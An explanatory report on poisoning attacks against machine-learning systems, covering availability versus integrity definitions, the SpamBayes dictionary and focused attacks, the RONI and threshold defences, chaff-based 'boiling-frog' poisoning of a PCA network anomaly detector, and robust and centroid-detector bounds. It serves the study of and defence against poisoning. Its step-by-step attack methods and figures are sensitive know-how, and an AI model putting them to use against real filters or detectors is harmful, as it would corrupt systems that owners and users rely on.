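# Availability and integrity poisoning attacks on machine learning: goals, effects, measurement and detection

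## What availability and integrity attacks are, and how the definitions differ

A poisoning attack makes a machine-learning model misbehave by corrupting its training data or the updates that contributors send during training. Researchers sort these attacks by the attacker's aim. An availability attack degrades the model on most inputs until it is no longer worth using. An integrity attack makes the model go wrong on inputs the attacker chooses, while it otherwise appears to work normally. The earliest examples come from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces poisoning attacks to a 2006 attack on a worm-signature generator and a 2008 attack on spam filters, and lists later ones against malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

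The terms "availability" and "integrity" are older than machine learning, and security researchers disagree on how they apply to it. The same attack can count as an availability attack in one paper and an integrity attack in another. Popular accounts add to the confusion by associating availability with noisy data and integrity with slow decline.

### From training data to a released model, and back

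Imagine a shopping site that wants to block fake reviews. Nobody can write down reliable rules for spotting them, so the site collects thousands of old reviews, attaches the label "fake" or "genuine" to each, and runs a training algorithm over the lot. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, the algorithm looks for the function f that makes the following sum as small as possible:

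Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

Here x is a review, y is its label and ℓ is the loss, which penalizes predictions that differ from the label. Each training example contributes one term to the sum, so anyone who inserts examples into the training data adds terms, and the algorithm fits these as readily as the legitimate ones.

According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), the developer next usually alternates between training and validation until the model performs well enough, then checks it on a test set. The test set has to be independent of the training data for the score to be meaningful. After testing, the model is used on new inputs.

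Many systems continue to be trained after release. The wording of both spam and legitimate mail changes over time, so *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, for instance every week, on the mail its users receive. Other systems, called online learners, train continuously. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that such a system changes its predictions by design, which gives an attacker a chance to influence how they change.

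All of this assumes stationarity, meaning that future inputs will resemble the training examples. Real data often violate this assumption even without an attacker. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) add in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker with some control over the examples can easily violate it.

An attacker can gain that control without a break-in if the system learns from what the public sends it. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption and examine how it applies to a mail filter. If the owner retrains on all mail, whatever the attacker sends becomes training data. If staff label the mail by hand, the attack messages still enter the training data, correctly labelled as spam. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes offers limited protection, since the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

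Developers who take their data from elsewhere are exposed in other ways. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes an attacker who releases a new dataset, or a doctored copy of a known one, for others to use. Another entry, *Data*, adds that an attacker can change the labels when developers hire outside firms to label private data. Some large datasets are little more than lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

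How much an outsider can tamper with also depends on how much of the work the developer does. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the poisoning literature, begins with a developer who trains a model from scratch on outside data, where the risk comes from the data. A developer who fine-tunes a model that someone else has trained may also inherit its faults. A customer who sends data to an outside firm and gets back a finished model gives up control of the whole training process, but can still measure the model's accuracy on separate data. In federated learning, many participants train locally and send model updates to a central server, so a participant can poison the shared model by sending a malicious update.

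### Terms and measures

Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage. Altering an input so that an untouched model gets it wrong is evasion. Integrity attacks by poisoning take two main forms. Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong on particular inputs that the attacker leaves unmodified, such as the reviews of one seller. A backdoor makes the model wrong on inputs that contain a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase that the attacker plants in training examples and later adds to chosen inputs. A backdoor can affect almost any input, but it still counts as an integrity attack because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

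"Noise" can mean random or crafted corruption. Random noise doesn't depend on the model, as when labels are changed by coin toss. Crafted noise consists of small changes the attacker computes to mislead training, often too small for a person to see in a photograph. Label flipping, which means giving training examples wrong labels, can be random or chosen.

Mislabelling also happens by accident. Berghoff and colleagues report that it can reach 30 percent of a dataset, so a moderate rate of wrong labels is poor evidence of an attack. A moderate rate may also be too low to ruin a model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who relies on label flipping may have to poison a large percentage of the data to do so.

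That percentage is the poison fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If the attacker adds m examples to n honest ones, the fraction is m / (n + m), so 100 planted reviews added to 9,900 honest ones make 1 percent. The fraction matters because almost any attack works if the fraction is high enough. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that it is difficult to see how a model could learn anything useful if the attacker controls all the training data, so they concentrated on intermediate cases and asked how much influence an attacker needs.

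Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on untampered test data. Attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the review filter gets 950 of 1,000 test reviews right, and only two of the thousand concern the seller whom the attacker wants to help. If the attack turns both from right to wrong, clean accuracy falls only from 95 to 94.8 percent, which is easy to miss, while the attack success rate on those two reviews is 100 percent. An availability attack does its damage by lowering clean accuracy, which is why Vassilev and colleagues say that standard performance metrics usually reveal one.

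### Where the sources draw the line

The older definitions are based on a detector's errors. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described a system that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. Such a system can miss an intrusion (a false negative) or raise an alarm over harmless traffic (a false positive). They defined an integrity attack as one that results in false negatives, and an availability attack, a broader class, as one that causes so many errors of both types that the system becomes effectively unusable. They used a separate axis, from targeted to indiscriminate, to describe whether the attacker cares about one input or many. Another axis separated "causative" attacks, which influence training and so correspond to poisoning, from "exploratory" attacks, which only probe the model.

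Two years later Nelson and colleagues restated the scheme for spam filters and narrowed availability attacks to those that cause false positives, meaning legitimate mail that the filter keeps from its reader. Barreno and colleagues published a slightly looser version in 2010, in which availability attacks cause denial of service, "usually via false positives". It also treats each axis as a spectrum, especially specificity. Under these definitions, a fake review that gets published is an integrity failure and a genuine review that disappears is an availability failure, whether the attacker targets one seller or all of them.

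The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues instead divides poisoning by how many inputs it affects. Availability poisoning typically causes indiscriminate degradation on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity on a small set of them. The direction of the error doesn't affect the classification, so some experiments are classified differently. For example, one of the spam-filter attacks by Nelson and colleagues keeps a single expected message, such as a competitor's bid, from reaching the victim. They call it a targeted availability attack because the filter blocks legitimate mail, but under NIST's scheme it is targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity attack.

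Classifying attacks by how broadly they degrade a model also leaves some cases unclear. An attacker might spoil the model for one whole group of inputs, such as all reviews of kitchenware. Vassilev and colleagues discuss these "subpopulation" attacks under targeted poisoning, but they don't say how large a group must be for the attack to count as general degradation. Their classification is also not entirely consistent. They list under availability an attack on detectors that guard industrial control systems, in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. This is clearly an integrity attack by the 2006 definition, but either heading is defensible, because a detector that misses real attacks is arguably no longer worth having.

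Cinà and colleagues avoid some of this by recording more about each attack: the security violation (integrity, availability or privacy), which inputs are affected, and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or will accept any. Vassilev and colleagues say this survey inspired their own classes of poisoning, and Alina Oprea is an author of both works, so their coarser NIST division looks more like a simplification than a disagreement.

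ATLAS uses "integrity" differently again. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes an attacker who degrades a model's performance to reduce confidence in the system over time, while the owner spends money on repairs and on doing the work by hand. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes an attacker who makes a dataset less useful and less trusted. NIST's scheme would classify such general degradation as an availability attack. ATLAS also does not separate the two goals when it describes the method. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers both changes limited to certain categories or topics and general loss of performance.

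MITRE's choice of word has a reasonable basis. In ordinary IT security, integrity means that data are guaranteed to be complete, correct and free from tampering, and by that standard every poisoning attack violates it. Berghoff and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, where they say that the prevalent attacks on availability result from violating the integrity of a system's output on a large scale. But they keep the usual terms because the field has adopted them.

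This report covers systems from spam filters to language models, so breadth is the more practical criterion for choosing between the definitions. Barreno and colleagues limited their 2010 analysis to problems with two classes and warned that extending their error analysis to more classes is not straightforward. A model that writes paragraphs has no obvious equivalent of a false positive. The rest of this report therefore uses NIST's meanings of availability and integrity, and notes where a source uses the terms differently.

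### Goal, means and speed

Popular descriptions often present the two attacks as opposites. CyberDefenders' *Data Poisoning*, a glossary entry from a training company, calls integrity attacks "stealthy and surgical" and availability attacks "loud". A common shorthand goes further and conflates the attacker's goal with what the attacker alters and how fast the damage occurs. It describes availability attackers as adding noise and integrity attackers as gradually degrading the model.

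Availability attacks do not always rely on noise. Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter unusable with correctly labelled messages that contained long lists of ordinary words. Integrity attacks, in turn, need not be subtle. Vassilev and colleagues say that attackers who control the labels can insert several examples with the label they want, and the model will learn the wrong answer.

The speed of an attack is also a poor guide to its goal. The general degradation in ATLAS happens over time, whereas a backdoor can be in place after a single training run. But when Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual attacks may be hard to detect, they meant attacks on the training of online learners in general. Speed also depends on whether one times the change to the model or the harm it causes. A model can change overnight and do no harm for months, as with the hidden vulnerabilities in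 MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, which stay inactive until an input with the trigger arrives.

The shorthand is partly right about incentives. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that users who detect a failure may abandon the system, and that the risks can be even greater if they don't detect it. An availability attacker may be content for users to abandon the system, and so has less need to avoid notice. For example, the user of a ruined spam filter switches it off and then sees all the spam, which may have been the attacker's goal. An integrity attacker needs people to keep trusting the model, and so has more reason to move slowly if the owner compares each new version with the last. But these are tendencies, and an investigator who infers the goal from the attack's speed will sometimes be wrong.

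The table gives an invented example of each possible combination, using the review filter and assuming the site retrains it weekly. "Deliberate" covers any change the attacker selects or computes, including chosen labels, specially written text and crafted noise.

| What the attacker wants | What the attacker alters | How fast the damage comes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Random | At once | A rival pays a crowd to label nearly all of one week's reviews by coin toss, and the next model is little better than guessing. |
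| Availability | Random | Gradually | The crowd spoils a slightly larger share of the labels each week, until the site's staff go back to reading reviews by hand. |
| Availability | Deliberate | At once | The rival floods the site with obvious fakes full of words that real buyers use, and the next model blocks most genuine reviews. |
| Availability | Deliberate | Gradually | The rival posts a few dozen such fakes a week, each batch with a new set of common words, and the filter blocks more honest buyers every month. |
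| Integrity | Deliberate | At once | A seller plants reviews that contain an odd phrase and gets them labelled genuine. The next model passes any fake with that phrase. |
| Integrity | Deliberate | Gradually | A seller posts harmless reviews that come a little closer each week to a planned advertisement, until the filter lets the advertisement through. |

No row pairs integrity with random corruption. Coin tosses affect every seller alike, so they cannot single out the inputs an integrity attacker cares about. An attacker who tosses coins only for one seller's reviews has deliberately chosen where to corrupt. The row is also missing partly because of how NIST defines integrity attacks. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues allowed for an indiscriminate integrity attack, which aims to get at least one intrusion through, no matter which. Random labels that let a few fake reviews past the filter would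 qualify under that definition.

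## A spam filter trained on poisoned mail

SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from mail its users have already sorted. People had downloaded it more than 700,000 times by 2008, when Nelson and colleagues tried two poisoning attacks on it. The dictionary attack makes the filter misfile as much legitimate mail as possible, so that the user gives up and switches it off. The focused attack keeps the user from seeing one expected message. Nelson and colleagues called both availability attacks, but the focused attack is targeted poisoning in the terms of NIST (2025).

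In both attacks, the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the header. The organisation that runs the filter always labels the attack messages as spam when training it.

### How the filter scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many spam and how many legitimate messages contain each one. Repeating a word within a message makes no difference. From these counts the filter calculates a raw score for each word w:

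P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate ("ham") messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail.

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 100 of the legitimate messages and 10 of the spam messages. The word's spam score is 10 / (10 + 100), or about 0.09. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the organisation trains on them as spam. The word now appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.52.

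A second formula pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value x:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the weight given to x. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the adjustment barely changes the score of the word in the example, because more than a hundred messages contain it.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n remaining scores with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

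I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S is the same expression as H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H is close to 1 when the words point to spam, and S is close to 1 when they point to legitimate mail. By default, a message counts as legitimate if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues treat a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad as one marked spam, because the reader either has to search another folder for it or has to face all the unsure spam in the inbox.

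These cut-offs help explain why so few messages do so much damage. The word in the example was evidence that a message was legitimate when it scored 0.09. Its new score of 0.52 falls in the range the filter ignores, so the filter loses that evidence. Rarer words can even become evidence of spam. With the same settings, the score of a word found in 10 legitimate messages and no spam rises from about 0.05 to about 0.90 after the 101 attack messages.

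### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues derived the best attack message from two properties of the formulas. Adding a word to the attack doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack, and the best attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail includes every possible word. The researchers simulated this ideal attack and tested two practical versions. One used the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary. The other used the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet posts, which include slang and misspellings missing from the dictionary.

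In practical versions of this attack, the attacker has to understand roughly how the filter learns, but can send emails filled with dictionary words without having seen any of the victim's mail. NIST describes the attack as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the training algorithm, the training data and the model, which is more than these versions require.

Nelson and colleagues used the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which is based on Enron email and contains 39,399 legitimate messages and 52,790 spam messages. They built training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages and added attack messages amounting to between 0.1 and 10 percent of the set. They compared the poisoned filter with a clean one using ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the mail into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*,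 a doctoral thesis that covers the same attacks, reports that neither the size of the training set nor the proportion of spam in it made much difference.

With 101 attack messages, or 1 percent of a 10,000-message set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The Aspell version did less damage because people write many words that aren't in a dictionary. Barreno and colleagues argued in 2010 that even its false-positive rate of 10 percent makes a filter unusable. That is a judgement about what people would tolerate, but it seems reasonable for a filter that hides one legitimate message in ten. The attack takes effect after the filter is retrained just once on the attack messages.

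The visibility of the damage depends on what the owner measures. In a later test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, Barreno and colleagues found that a clean filter correctly labelled 97 percent of legitimate mail and 80 percent of spam. After an Aspell attack at 1 percent, it correctly labelled 66 percent of legitimate mail and 98 percent of spam. An owner who tracked only how much spam the filter caught would therefore see an improvement. On mail that is half spam, overall accuracy falls only modestly, from 88.5 to 82 percent, even though the filter now fails to label a third of legitimate messages correctly.

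The 1 percent figure also understates how much data the attacker supplies. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 attack messages, or 2 percent, the Usenet messages together contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell messages 7 times as many. The attack messages therefore made up about 86 percent or more of all tokens. Each was roughly 300 times as long as an average message, so a check on the volume of text would catch an attack that a check on the number of messages would miss.

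Nelson and colleagues suggest that attackers could adapt to checks on message size, but chose not to pursue that arms race. Under the scoring formula, splitting messages to pass such checks weakens the attack. If the attacker cuts each Usenet message into 300 messages of ordinary length, the 101 messages become 30,300, and the word from the earlier example still appears in only 101 of them. Its score then rises from 0.09 to about 0.14, instead of the 0.52 it reaches when the messages are left whole. A shorter list of the words most common in the victim's mail would be a better compromise, though it requires some knowledge of that mail.

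### The focused attack

An attacker who knows what message to expect needs far fewer words. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor tries to block a rival's bid by sending the client spam that contains the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it treats those names as evidence of spam and is likely to keep the bid out of the client's inbox. The ideal attack message contains exactly the words of the target message.

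To test the attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and built clean inboxes of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They let the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability and sent 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words, 60 percent of the targets changed from legitimate to unsure or spam. They describe the 300 messages as 16 percent of the original training mail, but 300 is 6 percent of 5,000.

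An attacker who guesses only some of the words can still succeed, because the scores of guessed words rise a lot while those of missed words fall very little. In the earlier example, the 101 attack messages increase the total number of spam messages, but this lowers the score of a word they leave out only from 0.091 to 0.089.

In the original study, when the attacker guessed half the target's words and sent 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time. In Barreno's later runs, the same attack succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, averaged over 200 runs. He doesn't explain the difference, but the message headers may have played a part. In the original test, each attack message used the whole header of a real spam message. Barreno did this too, but made sure that the header correctly described the format of the new body. A mismatch could have led the filter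 to misread some of the original attack messages. Whatever the reason for the difference, the 60 percent figure probably understates what a focused attack can do.

The experimenters tested the dictionary attack on a general test set but the focused attack only on its target emails, so the results don't show how much the focused attack affected the filtering of other mail. They could measure the focused attack's success because they had the target emails. The client in the example can't run that test before the bid arrives, and may never learn that it went to the spam folder.

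### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each new message before the filter trains on it. (NIST expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", which is a mistake.) In the fuller version that Barreno and colleagues tested in 2010, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with about 1,000 messages already in the training data, and set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages for calibration.
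2. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training set and a second on the same set plus the candidate message.
4. Compare how many legitimate and how many spam messages in the quiz the two filters label correctly, and average the change over the three pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the calibration messages, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results. Reject the candidate if its effect on either kind of mail is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

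The small training sets matter because the effect of one message is much clearer among 100 others than among 10,000. The procedure also relies on a starting pool that the attacker hasn't already poisoned.

The first trial in 2008 was smaller still, with 20 messages for training and 50 for the quiz. Every dictionary message reduced the filter's correct answers on legitimate mail by an average of at least 6.8, while the worst of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced them by 4.4. A threshold between these values separated the two groups perfectly. In the 2010 test, RONI again rejected every dictionary message, each of which lay more than five standard deviations from the median. It rejected only 7 percent of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 percent when the attacker knew them all.

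The table gives Barreno and colleagues' results for attacks at 1 percent of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. The dictionary rows show the share of all legitimate test mail that the filter labelled correctly, and the focused rows show the same measure for the targeted messages only.

| Attack | Labelled legitimate, without RONI | Labelled legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, all possible tokens | 4.6% | 95% |
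| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Aspell words | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of words guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words known | 0% | 21% |

RONI can detect only harm that shows up in the quiz. A dictionary message raises the scores of words that occur in almost any legitimate mail, so the filter also does worse on some quiz messages. A focused message harms one future message, and the quiz may contain no similar message. RONI rejects more focused messages as the attacker guesses more of the target's words, probably because the attack then shares more words with the quiz messages. A client who expected an attack on bids might therefore improve detection by adding old bids to the quiz, but would have to guess the target in advance.

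The defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It wrongly rejected 2.8 percent of clean legitimate messages and 3.1 percent of clean spam. After this pruning, accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 97 to 95 percent, although accuracy on spam rose from 80 to 87 percent, perhaps because training on some ordinary spam makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long because the filter had to retrain several times for each message, though Barreno and colleagues had not tried to optimise the code. They also warn that RONI might reject a new kind of spam just because it differs from earlier spam, and so slow the learning that retraining is meant to provide.

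One participant on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adding RONI to stop the less targeted attack. In *interesting paper*, Van Gasse (2008) replied that he thought he was already doing something like it intuitively when he trained his filter by hand. Barreno doubted that anyone except the most sophisticated users could tell whether a given spam message would damage the filter. A person might well notice an email containing an entire dictionary, but a short focused message would be much harder to spot.

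### Moving the thresholds

The second defence leaves the attack messages in the training data and changes the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail but tends to raise the scores of spam too. If spam still ranks above legitimate mail, new thresholds could separate the two again. Nelson and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 with ones that the filter recalculates from its own training data.

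They trained a filter on half of the data and used it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, some messages fall on the wrong side, either as spam that scores below t or as legitimate mail that scores above it. The researchers calculated the share of these misplaced messages that are spam:

g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

When the threshold is low, little spam falls below it and a lot of legitimate mail falls above it, so g is close to 0. As the threshold rises, so does g. One version of the defence set the lower cut-off where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. Another used 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower "unsure" band.

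In a preliminary test on 10,000-message inboxes, the filter no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam, no matter how many dictionary messages the researchers added, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1 percent of the inbox. The user would lose less legitimate mail but would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, which gives a spammer much of what the dictionary attack was meant to achieve.

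## A network anomaly detector poisoned over several weeks

Gradual poisoning spreads the change over many rounds of retraining, whereas the attacks on SpamBayes need only one. An early example involves a detector that monitors a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The operator retrains the detector every week on recent traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controls a single site on the network can send extra traffic, or "chaff", during the weeks of retraining so that the detector misses a later flood.

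Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) classify this as a targeted integrity attack in *Integrity Attack Case Study*. The attacker wants the detector to miss one planned flood and wants to avoid suspicion beforehand. The classification is the same under the NIST taxonomy, since the attack harms detection mainly along one route.

### How the detector learns normal traffic

A flow is all the traffic that enters a backbone network at one site and leaves at another. The detector measures only the total volume on each link, not the individual flows, and a flow usually crosses several links. Rubinstein and colleagues used data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. It has 54 links, counting two for each of the 15 two-way connections between sites, plus one entry link and one exit link at each site. A reading every five minutes gives 2,016 readings a week, each a list of 54 volumes.

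These volumes tend to rise and fall together, because a busy afternoon affects most of the network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such shared patterns. It subtracts each link's average and looks for the direction in the 54-dimensional space along which the readings vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The detector keeps four of these directions, because normal traffic lies close to the space they span. The part of a reading that they can't explain is the residual:

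r = y − VVᵀy

Here y is the reading with the averages subtracted, and the four columns of V are the directions the detector has kept. The detector raises an alarm if the residual is larger than a statistical threshold.

A flood adds traffic to every link on its route. Let a be a list of 54 numbers, with 1 for each link on the route and 0 for the others. A flood of size b adds b(a − VVᵀa) to the residual. This addition is zero if the four directions can reproduce a exactly, and it gets larger the less of a they can reproduce. The attacker therefore wants the detector to learn the route as one of its normal patterns.

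### Chaff that changes the model

PCA chooses its directions by variance alone, and the attacker can add variance. Suppose the chaff follows the route a, varies independently of ordinary traffic and has variance s². The variance of the poisoned readings along any direction v of length 1 is then

vᵀΣv + s²(v · a)²

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the honest traffic. The second term is largest when v points along the route, so enough chaff turns one of the detector's directions towards it.

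In a simplified example, the detector keeps only one direction. Honest traffic has a variance of 100 along the daily pattern and 10 along the attacker's route, which is at right angles to it. The clean detector keeps the daily pattern, so a flood along the route shows up in full in the residual. Chaff with a variance of 95 raises the variance along the route to 105, which exceeds that of the daily pattern. After retraining, the detector keeps the route instead, and a flood along it leaves no residual. On a real network, the route overlaps with several patterns, so the directions the detector keeps usually turn only partway toward the route, and the flood becomes harder to detect but doesn't disappear completely.

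A constant stream of chaff would achieve nothing, since it only raises the average that PCA subtracts. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two ways of varying it. In "Scaled Bernoulli", the attacker chooses a route and, in each interval, randomly sends either nothing or a fixed amount θ along it. The average is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, so doubling θ quadruples the variance. In "Add-More-If-Bigger", the attacker watches the traffic entering the network at the compromised site and sends more chaff the further this traffic rises above its average.

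The attacker sent chaff for one week and launched the flood the next, after the detector had retrained. A clean detector missed 4 percent of floods. Add-More-If-Bigger raised this to 8 percent with 4 percent more traffic on the links along the route, and to 24 percent with 10 percent more. Scaled Bernoulli was less effective. Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector.

Later publications from the same group report a slightly stronger effect. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated three poisoning schemes and again found that they substantially increase the attacker's chance of evading detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with NIST's taxonomy, distinguishes three such schemes by what the attacker knows. An uninformed attacker sends chaff at random, a locally informed one sees traffic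 at the compromised site, and a globally informed one knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The globally informed attacker is impossible in practice but shows the limits of the method. For the locally informed attacker, 10 percent more traffic raised the share of missed floods from 3.67 to 28 percent. Rubinstein's doctoral dissertation, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, gives the increase as sevenfold, compared with sixfold in 2008.

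These percentages measure how much the attacker alters the data, not the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. Huang and colleagues use this measure because the attacker changes many readings slightly and controls none completely, since every reading includes other people's traffic. A spammer, by contrast, adds a few messages and controls everything in them. A network operator who looked for a small set of suspicious training examples, as RONI does in a spam filter, would have no obvious set to remove.

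### Spreading the chaff over several weeks

Ten percent more traffic on a few links might attract attention. In what the researchers call a boiling-frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and increases it every week. Huang and colleagues describe an operator who takes a sensible precaution against poisoning, which is to delete any reading that the current detector flags before training the next one. The attack then proceeds as follows:

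1. In the first week, the attacker sends so little chaff that the detector flags few of the affected readings.
2. The operator deletes the flagged readings and trains a new detector on the rest, which still contain most of the chaff.
3. The new detector tolerates slightly more variation along the route, so the attacker can send more chaff in the second week without many more alarms.
4. After enough rounds, the attacker stops the chaff and launches the flood.

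The precaution fails because last week's detector, which is already partly poisoned, filters the data used to train this week's. In the 2008 study, an increase of 5 percent a week gave the attacker a 50 percent chance of evading detection after three weeks. The study describes the 5 percent as a rise in traffic volume, which would leave traffic about 16 percent above its original level after three weeks. Huang and colleagues describe it as growth in the chaff, in which case the total depends on how much chaff the attacker began with.

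The experiments used weekly growth rates of 1, 2, 5 and 15 percent over as long as 20 weeks. The two faster schedules sharply increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice. The abstract of *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that boiling-frog attacks need much less chaff than short attacks and only moderately more time. An attacker can therefore make the poisoning harder to notice by spending moderately more time on it, provided nobody discovers the compromised site in the meantime.

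### A detector that gives less weight to bursts

*Antidote* defends against poisoning by replacing PCA with PCA-GRID, a version from robust statistics, which designs estimates to withstand unusual data. Like PCA, PCA-GRID looks for the directions in which the readings are most spread out, but it measures spread in a way that a few extreme readings can't dominate.

For example, the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2. If a burst of chaff changes the 12 to 60, the variance rises to 409. The median absolute deviation, a robust alternative, is the median of the values' distances from their median. It is 1 both before and after the burst. An attacker who relies on bursts therefore gains little influence over the directions the detector keeps.

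Joseph and colleagues report that the robust detector withstands poisoning and has a significantly lower false-positive rate than the original when the training data are poisoned. The lower rate matters because chaff also makes the original detector raise more false alarms, which the operator may notice. However, a median resists bursts only while they affect a minority of readings, and the attacker can send chaff more often. PCA-GRID also remains sensitive to the alarm threshold and the number of directions it keeps, so an operator who switches to it can't simply keep the old settings.

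### How far patience can take an attacker

The Abilene experiments leave open whether a patient attacker always wins. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) answers this mathematically for a simpler detector. The detector averages its n training points to get a centroid and flags any new point more than a distance r from it. It then updates the centroid with the points it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point that initially lies outside the sphere of radius r around the centroid.

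The best strategy is to submit points on the very edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious point. The detector accepts each one, the centroid moves a little, and the edge moves with it. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centroid has moved divided by r. Its growth depends on what the detector does with old data:

- If the detector remembers everything, each new point counts for less than the one before, and after i attack points D is at most ln(1 + i/n).
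- If the detector keeps a window of fixed size n and effectively removes an average point for each new one, D = i/n.

With 1,000 training points, moving the centroid by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. The first detector is safer but adapts ever more slowly to real changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Other ways of choosing which point to discard didn't solve the problem. When the detector removed the old point nearest to the new one, the attacker still made steady progress in simulations, and made it faster with more dimensions.

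Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on web requests recorded at a research institute, with 250 training points and 20 kinds of exploit. The detector accepted some exploits without any poisoning, and the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35 percent of the training points to get an exploit accepted.

So far the attacker controls all new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of it and the rest is honest, the honest points pull the centroid back. The expected displacement changes from one step to the next as follows:

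E(Dᵢ₊₁) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n) · E(Dᵢ) + ν/n

The attacker's points push the centroid with constant strength, while the honest points pull it back more strongly the further it moves. The two effects balance when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 percent of the data can move the centroid by about 0.053 radii on average. Moving it by half a radius on average requires a third of the data.

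This bound assumes that the detector always accepts honest points. In practice, some of them fall outside the sphere as it moves, so the detector flags them and stops learning from them. The pull weakens just when the detector needs it most. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. If the false-alarm rate exceeds α, the operator loads a safe earlier state and temporarily switches off updating. The expected displacement is then at most

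(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

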